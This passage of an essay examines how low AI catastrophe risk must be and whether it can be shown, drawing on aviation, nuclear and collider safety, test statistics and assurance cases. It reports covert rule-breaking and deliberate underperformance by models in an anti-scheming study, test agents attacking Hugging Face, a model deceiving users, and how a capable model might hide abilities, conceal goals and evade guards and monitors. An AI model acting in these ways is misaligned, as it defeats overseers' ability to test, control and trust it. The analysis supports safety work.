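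Tegmark's demand is reasonable, but AI researchers are less equipped to meet it than the Los Alamos physicists were. The physicists had a theory of how hot gas gains and loses energy. AI researchers have no comparable theory of their systems' goals, so for now a company's Compton constant would be closer to a forecaster's guess than to a calculation. Publishing it could still help, because if one company put the chance at 1% and another at 20%, both would have to explain their assumptions.

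### Limits proposed for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby use a scale of four assurance levels, each tied to the failure rate it could support. Weak assurance could support a rate of one in a thousand, modest one in a million, and strong, which aircraft need, one in a billion. For the existential risks that people attribute to AGI, they suggest "exceptional" assurance, at one in a trillion. They call the whole scale speculative because the right values depend on how many systems are in use, what people use them for and how much harm they could do.

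A limit of one in a trillion per hour is lenient by the standard of expected loss, though it sounds extremely strict. An airliner with 300 people on board and a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of catastrophic failure has an expected loss of 0.0000003 lives an hour. An AI system with a one-in-a-trillion chance per hour of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 0.008 lives an hour. This is about 27,000 times the airliner's expected loss, because the AI system could kill about 27 million times as many people but is only a thousand times less likely to fail.

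Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to around one in 100 million per year. Price takes his figure from commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, so he would presumably want the real limit to be lower.

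These limits differ widely, but even the lower estimates of the danger exceed them. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, 1 in 20,000 a year, is 5,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who accepts his limit and wants to deploy AGI therefore has to argue that even the superforecasters are far too pessimistic.

Koessler and colleagues explain how a company or regulator could choose a number, but don't propose one themselves. The limit could, for instance, be on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. Whoever sets the limit must weigh the harm against the benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose whether to err towards caution or permission.

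The benefits are particularly hard to weigh. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit. The same method would undervalue AI if its main benefit were scientific knowledge that no company could charge for.

Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk limit to settle decisions by itself. They recommend using it to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company might decide how much of an increase in the risk of a biological attack it would accept, then work out how much help with making a weapon a model could give before the risk rose that far. Testing whether a model gives that much help is easier than estimating the chance of an attack.

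In 2025, the AI industry was still far from setting risk limits as precisely as aviation does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies eventually state their limits as probability multiplied by severity. Until they can, it suggests attaching a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This example is only meant to illustrate the format, but it is very permissive, since a 10% yearly risk amounts to 65% over ten years.

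*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Elon Musk's xAI a score of 0% for expressing its limits fully in numbers. The company's policy concentrates on requests with a "non-trivial risk" of causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This defines the harm precisely but leaves "non-trivial" open, so one executive might apply the term to a 1% risk and another only to a 20% risk.

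### Why a limit needs a unit

The proposed figures can't be compared until they cover the same period and the same number of systems. Bloomfield and Rushby give their aircraft figure per hour but attach no unit to the one in a trillion. If that is also a rate per hour of operation, it becomes the following:

| Systems running all the time | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 114 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
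| 1,000 | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 114 | 58% |

The limit is almost the same as Russell's for a single system, but for a million systems it allows more than a 50% chance of catastrophe within a century. The table assumes that each system is a separate source of danger. Copies of one model may share the same flaw, so a million of them may carry far less than a million times the risk of one.

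Price's figure is hard to apply outside aviation because it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight. If each model release counted as a flight, and companies released 100 models a year, the limit would allow one catastrophe every 100,000 years on average. If each chatbot conversation counted as a flight, and people had a billion a day, it would allow an average of 100 catastrophes a day.

The best unit depends on the kind of danger. A rate per hour suits a part that may wear out at any moment. It is a poor fit for the fear about the atmosphere, because air either can sustain the reaction or it can't, and repeating the same test would not have added a new risk each time. An AI model with a hidden flaw in its objectives may be more like the atmosphere, since much of the risk comes with the decision to release it. A limit per model makes more sense for that danger.

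Society, however, cares about the total risk. If ten companies each released ten models a year, and every model had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. I therefore think the most useful limit would cover all AI development in a year, with a regulator dividing it among companies and models. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach to American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

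### Who may set the limit

The FAA, rather than Boeing, decides how rare a catastrophic failure of an airliner must be. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators are the most legitimate authorities to set limits for AI, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. A company that sets its own limit can choose one its product already meets.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, insist that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, a technical expert's role ends with working out how large a risk is. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decided how much risk everyone else must accept.

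Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over that decision. They argue that talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks has become an excuse for holding military AI to weaker standards than older technology. One can accept their point about who should decide while taking the existential risks more seriously than they do, because the public has even more reason to want a say if the danger is real.

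British nuclear policy shows how the public can take part. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired a public inquiry into nuclear power, made a recommendation that led the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish an account of nuclear risks in 1988. HSE believed the public ought to know how these risks compared with other dangers and how operators control them. Tolerable risk is still central to the framework of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees the industry.

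Public involvement also changes the answer, since people care about more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government consulted the public and required commercial providers of such activities to have a licence, even though the activities had a low death rate. People are also less forgiving of machines than of human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster even if driverless cars cut Germany's yearly road deaths from 3,200 to 320. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that such cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

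Unlike the decision-makers in these examples, a government that judged the risk of AI takeover from its own companies tolerable would be deciding for billions of people who cannot vote it out. The ministers who judged the risk at Canvey Island tolerable, for instance, answered to the people who lived there. Unless governments agree on a common limit, the government that tolerates the most risk will in effect set the limit for everyone.

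## Can so small a risk be demonstrated?

The limits proposed for AI range from about one in 100 million a year to one in a trillion. To show that a system meets such a limit, a developer can run it many times and count the failures, or argue from knowledge of the system and the world that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Aircraft makers do both. Neither method can yet show that the risk from an advanced AI system is that small.

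### How long the tests would take

Suppose a system has the same small probability, p, of failing in every trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, provided that no trial affects another. Testers who see a clean record want to know which values of p would make that record a lucky accident. If they accept a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion, they solve

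(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, pn must be about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. If a lift makes 300 trips without a fault, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100, but nobody can tell yet whether it is 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000.

If each trial is an hour of operation, the rule gives these testing times:

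| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 4 centuries at most |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 342 million years | 342,000 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, around 115,000 years of testing, for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because they require less confidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for n hours without failing has a chance of n/(n + t) of surviving another t hours, which is 50% when t equals n. So even 50% confidence that a system will run for a billion hours without failing requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

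Butler and Finelli reach almost the same number by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once in 10 billion hours. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

Testing can sometimes run much faster than real use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours of operation can be simulated in 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control, which handles about ten inputs a second, but it might help with chatbots. If people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot every day, its maker could in principle run three billion test conversations in a few days, though somebody would still have to judge whether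 the model behaved well in each one. A takeover, however, would not fit into one conversation. If an AI agent might take a year to gain control of an organisation, each realistic trial would also take a year.

### Why fixing faults is not enough

When a system fails in testing, developers find the cause, repair it and carry on testing, so the system improves. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how slowly this works. In one command-and-control system, testers had seen 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, and the average time to the next failure, estimated with a statistical model, was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run the system for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimated average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

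The reason is that common faults show up first. The later ones are rarer, so they take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, describes two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise about once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. In both cases, engineers drive a billion test miles and fix everything that goes wrong.

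With 100 kinds of dangerous surprise, each appears about ten times in a billion miles of testing, so the engineers will almost certainly find and fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, they find and fix only about 1,000, leaving about 99,000. The car then meets a dangerous surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million, an improvement of 1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the defects in language models as individually rare and very numerous, which fits the second case. If they are right, a company could fix every failure its testers report and leave its model almost as dangerous as before.

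Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to debug six programs to the aircraft standard. For one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. But they projected that the program would need 23 repairs, and that finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.

### What engineers gain by understanding the design

Regulators certify airliners without testing any of them for 115,000 years. They can do this because engineers first examine how the system works and why it should not fail, which gives them good reason to expect the tests to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this prior confidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference updates a probability using new evidence. The conservative version assumes the answer that makes the system look worst wherever the engineers don't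 know something.

Suppose that after studying a system's design, engineers are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. They then test the system for n hours and see no failures. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that they can expect another 10n hours without failure.

The worst fault is rare enough to escape the test but common enough to appear in use. For a further 10n hours of use, this is a fault with roughly a one-in-five chance of showing up during the test. Even in this worst case, the chance of getting through those 10n hours without a failure is about 96%. For engineers who knew nothing about the design, that chance would be n/(n + 10n), or 9%.

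Most of the 96% comes from the engineers' initial confidence, and the testing adds little. The remaining 4% would be far too much for a system that could end society. It would fall to one in a million only if the engineers' doubt about the design were already roughly one in a million before testing began.

Prior confidence also allows a cautious release in stages, known as bootstrapping. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. Under the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that use, and ten copies can complete them in six weeks. A first year without failures then supports a million hours, and the process repeats until the record covers the billion hours of a fleet's lifetime.

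Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that it is fair if the risk is tolerable from the beginning and then falls. Koopman criticises bootstrapping that relies on tests and experience alone, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design.

Neither condition holds for an AI system that could take over. Its failure would harm people beyond its first users, and nobody could use the experience in the second year. AI companies also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so even a perfect record for the earlier model would have been short, and it would not automatically apply to the new one.

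The larger obstacle is that nobody has that prior confidence in a neural network. Engineers can explain why a flight-control program keeps an aircraft level and check the explanation against the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training. Developers hope that a network which does well on its training examples will do well on similar ones, but they have no strong way to guarantee it. For example, changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer.

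Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but consider it well short of the understanding assurance needs. In their conference paper, they write that red-teaming and other tests from outside the model provide "very low confidence".

### When the test differs from the world

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knows how to predict its failure rate in one setting from its rate in another. The problem is much worse for general-purpose AI, because customers invent new uses after release. Some users also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, so a random sample of ordinary requests would underestimate how often it fails.

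Unlike a bridge, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested, using clues in the wording of a task. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before anti-scheming training and in 0.4% afterwards.

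That is a large improvement. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Even if none of it did, 0.4% is one in 250. The scenarios were designed to elicit covert actions, so this is not the rate in ordinary use, but it is far higher than one in a million.

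Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from even a very large number of tests. Suppose a model recognises 99 of every 100 tests and always behaves well when it does. Three million clean trials then include only 30,000 that show how it behaves in real use. Those 30,000 support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, rather than the 1 in a million that three million unrecognised tests would support. If the testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, they can't calculate a limit.

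A test can also make a model behave worse than it would elsewhere. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Without a test, they would not have had that reason to attack. Test results can therefore be biased in either direction, and running more of the same tests doesn't show how large the bias is.

Testers can look for this problem in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Schoen and colleagues learned from this reasoning that models suspected a test, but they warn that such evidence becomes less useful as models stop reasoning in standard English. Training could also make the reasoning look better without improving the behaviour, just as Carlsmith feared that training would remove only the lies that developers can detect. Alarming reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence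 is weaker evidence of safety.

### How physicists argued that colliders were safe

When people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might destroy the Earth, physicists had to rely on argument because they couldn't test the risk by switching the collider on a billion times. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three possible disasters. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

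Their best evidence was that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking one another and everything else for billions of years. About 10<sup>47</sup> collisions like RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached Earth, and space has not collapsed. RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> over its lifetime. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural total gives a probability of at most about 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> that RHIC would cause such a collapse.

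The argument was weaker for strangelets. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without turning it into strange matter. But they hit it at enormous speed, so any strangelet they made would also move fast and might break up, whereas a collider could make one that was almost at rest. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz avoided this problem by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would have ended up inside stars and destroyed them, so the number of exploding stars limits how often such strangelets can form. Even that limit fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy the Earth but not long enough to reach a star.

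The physicist Adrian Kent collected the published limits. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the main ones by the world's population, then about six billion. Doing the same for all of them gives:

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
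| Survival of the Moon, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Yet the physicists had described limits like these as very reassuring. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues claimed that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the risk were at their limit, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

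After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. They also acknowledged that every limit based on observation would fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, as Kent recounts in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. They maintained that theory alone ruled out a disaster.

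An upper limit on the risk doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, because the true risk could be much lower and, as Kent emphasises, may have been zero. He objected that physicists had decided for themselves what counted as safe, after seeing the numbers. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Based on a comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, he argued for a limit well below 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, more than a thousand times stricter than one in a trillion.

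The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, revived the debate a few years later. CERN commissioned a new review from five physicists, four of whom worked there. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and about 10<sup>31</sup> in the visible universe.

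Ellis and colleagues knew that slow particles might behave differently from fast ones, so they gave several arguments for their conclusion that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger". Any that the LHC made should vanish almost at once. If they lasted, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago without coming to harm. If they lasted and had no charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter for billions of years, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

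### When the argument may be wrong

Physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> at a conference. Such a number is hard to rely on because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is certain to be much larger.

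Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this difficulty into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only part of the formula that a safety report gives. The second half covers the possibility that the report is wrong.

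Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it does, the reader thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and gives that a 1-in-1,000 chance too. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million. In the same way, a traveller with a very punctual train is more likely to miss it by reading the wrong timetable than because it left early.

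Assuming only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts can also make mistakes when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

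RHIC's safety argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that the risk was small. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion therefore held, but RHIC had already been running for five years with a flawed safety argument.

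Doubt about an argument could just as easily lower a risk estimate of 50% as raise it, but with an estimate of one in a billion, the true figure can be much higher and hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out.

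The formula also applies to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million, the average risk is still about one in 10 million.

The best remedy is several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the work on black holes behind the LHC review because each argument covers the case where the previous one might fail. They still thought the review should not settle the question of the LHC's safety.

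### Why AI has no cosmic rays

The cosmic-ray argument worked because cosmic rays had already caused such collisions far more often than the physicists would, and at higher energies. Nobody has similar evidence for superintelligence. People have used AI systems for years without a takeover, but those systems were weaker than the ones that cause concern, so their record is like evidence from collisions less energetic than the planned ones.

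Doubt about the argument also matters more for AI than for colliders. The feared collider disasters required hypothetical particles or forces for which there was no evidence, so the world was probably safe even if the safety review contained a mistake. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build the capabilities that could make a takeover possible, and many researchers put the risk of a catastrophe at several per cent.

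Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a takeover is one in a trillion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of a takeover if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. To get the overall risk down to about one in a trillion, both chances would have to be around one in a million.

Independent arguments would help here too. A developer might argue that the model is unable to take over, that it has no goal of doing so, and that guards would stop it if it tried. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, the chance that all were wrong would be one in a million. But a model that was more capable than its developers realised could hide its abilities in tests, conceal its goals and get past the guards, so the single mistake of underestimating it could defeat all three arguments. Butler and Finelli found the same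 weakness in backup software. Engineers cannot assume that separately written programs fail independently, and checking whether they do takes an impractical amount of testing.

Price partly answers the objection that heavy assurance is an unreasonable demand because nobody can provide it. NASA had no large statistical trials of the Challenger's seals either, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements. They can't avoid the choice by waiting for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice.

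Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a system may need a very low failure rate, whether or not anyone can verify it, because of the harm a failure would do. Even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The lack of proof therefore counts against anyone who claims that the risk is one in a trillion. It doesn't show that the risk is acceptable or that the system is dangerous. But if the developer has the burden of proof, not knowing the risk is not enough to justify deployment.

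A company that had to report a risk below one in a trillion could produce a calculation, but it would mean little, because the chance of an error in it would be far greater than one in a trillion. This weakens the case for making a number the whole requirement. A regulator would learn more by asking what could make the company's safety argument wrong, who has tried to find its flaws, and which parts would still hold if another part failed.

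## What would assurance on this scale consist of?

Makers of critical systems start building the argument for safety long before they have anything to test. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work into eight steps: describing the environment, stating what the system must do, looking for hazards, setting safety requirements, checking that these cover the hazards, specifying the design, building and verifying it, and assembling the assurance case. An aircraft maker can carry out all eight, but an AGI developer could manage only parts of them. The developer could do more if it gave the system one specific job, such as maintaining a bank's software.

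### From the environment to the safety requirements

For an autopilot, the environment includes the aircraft, the weather, the trained pilots, and the sensors and their failure rates. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it or what they will connect it to. But the developer could describe the bank's servers and staff, the accounts an AI agent may use there, and its own data centre, where the model first runs. Describing even the data centre correctly is harder than it sounds. OpenAI, for example, thought it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

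Requirements state what a system must achieve without saying how. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode, for example, must keep the aircraft within a set range of a chosen height. A developer of banking software could require that customers' balances still add up after every change. Nobody can write an equally checkable requirement for a system meant to help anyone with any task.

In hazard analysis, engineers may ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if the output were a lie. Hazard analysis already works on narrow systems. Jatho and colleagues applied one method to an AI system that monitors prescriptions and to a face-recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

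Nuclear engineers keep the list of possible accidents manageable by choosing the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. It is hard to choose such a set for AI because the events can vary in so many ways, so developers discover some hazards only through use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Learning from failures in this way works well when they are small, but it would be a terrible way to learn about a takeover.

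Safety requirements limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. A developer could forbid the bank's agent from moving money or logging in to any machine outside an approved list, and engineers could check whether it followed both rules. They could not check whether it followed a rule against helping to disempower humanity, because the harm might come from thousands of individually permitted actions.

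Next, engineers check whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can create a new hazard, such as the failure of a fire-suppression system in an electronics bay, so they repeat the process until no new hazards appear. This step went wrong with the 737 MAX. Reviewers could draw up a useful list of hazards for the bank's agent because its access is limited, but for an AGI they would need a nearly complete list of the ways something cleverer than themselves might gain power.

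### From the design to the finished system

A specification describes how the system works. Engineers try to put the functions that matter most for safety into small, simple parts and protect those parts from the rest of the system. Nobody writes a specification of a neural network's inner workings, because training produces them. But a developer can specify what surrounds the network, including its permissions, its activity logs and the mechanism that shuts it down.

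Verification then involves three checks. Engineers have to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. For example, if a programmer needs two trigonometric functions and installs a library of two hundred, someone has to show that the other 198 can't cause trouble. The third check is close to hopeless for a language model, because almost everything in the model is extra. A bank that uses one to maintain its software gets a system that can also discuss virology and write phishing emails.

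Aircraft makers verify software mainly by reviewing the code, analysing it automatically and testing it. These methods are slow and expensive but, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, quite elementary. They work because people can read the code and understand what it does.

The last step, the assurance case, combines the results of the earlier steps. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it one of the three hardest and most failure-prone steps, along with hazard analysis and the check on the safety requirements. Even a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would mainly help with specification and verification, so much of the hardest work would remain.

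### Guards and independent layers

Where engineers can't verify the AI, they may be able to verify a guard around it. At the bank, a guard could sit between the agent and the payment system and block every transfer the agent attempts. If a guard needs AI, as in a self-driving car, engineers can put a simpler guard around it, and keep adding simpler guards until the outermost one is conventional software.

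Extra layers help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose two layers each miss 1 in 100 escape attempts. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a flaw in software that both layers use, about 1 attempt in 900 gets past both. Adding more layers with the same flaw could not bring the rate below 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that using different designs makes systems safer, but warn that it is very difficult to show by how much.

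Removing the means of causing a disaster is better still. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. This argument is much stronger than a calculation showing that a core with enough of that material would probably not melt into a dangerous shape.

OpenAI has moved towards this kind of argument since July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. The company now cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet, runs models on isolated virtual machines inside them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors what models do and what they write in their reasoning. This monitoring becomes less reliable if a model stops putting its intentions into words, but the network barrier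 does not depend on the model's honesty.

The difficulty comes at release, because many customers want agents that can use the internet. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as a model gains wider access. This order is uncomfortable on Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability view, because the company ends up trusting the model more just as the model becomes able to do more damage.

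### Why rigour is expensive

Bloomfield and Rushby insist that developers can't reach the highest levels of safety by applying ordinary good practice more diligently. Critical systems need different design methods and different kinds of justification. An engineer who watched one system for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career would see 80,000 hours of operation. If the system failed on average once in a billion hours, the engineer would have about a 1-in-12,500 chance of seeing a failure. Engineers can't learn from experience alone what that level of reliability looks like, so aviation needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call "massive investment in assurance".

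AI companies have begun to accept some delays for the sake of assurance. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened safeguards. It also held many other Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. In November the company acknowledged that it now releases models more slowly because it has introduced processes such as safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

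### How to build and attack an assurance case

An assurance case starts from the claim that people want to rely on, such as "this agent will not move money without permission". Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a strict version of the method, in which the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. This forces the writers to state assumptions that they might otherwise leave out. For example, if they argue that an agent is safe because they have dealt with three hazards, they must also show that there are no others.

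They then have to ask how much each piece of evidence is worth. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testers use a program to check whether each test result is correct. Their evidence that the program works is its good record with the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record is not evidence of how well the program checks results against the new ones.

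The same problem arises when a company updates an AI model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the company found that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra had.

Evidence is most valuable when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if the claim were false. If c is the claim, e the evidence, and ¬c means that the claim is false, one measure of the evidence's weight is

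(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)).

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here, but invented numbers show how the measure works. Suppose the claim is that a model has no hidden goals, and the evidence is that it passed every test. Suppose also that a model without hidden goals has a 95% chance of passing. If a model with hidden goals has only a 10% chance, the weight is 0.81. If such a model can recognise the tests and has a 90% chance of passing, the weight is 0.03, and the same test results are nearly worthless.

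An objection to the case is called a defeater. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, for instance because the agent may have known it was being tested. Others contradict the claim directly, for example a log showing that the agent moved money without asking. Authors have to include the defeaters in the case and either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

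Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case finished when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the conclusion. They set this high standard because people who write a case usually want the system to pass, and may overlook reasons why it shouldn't.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

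- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one, but it can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers, more capable than people, judge it to be safe.

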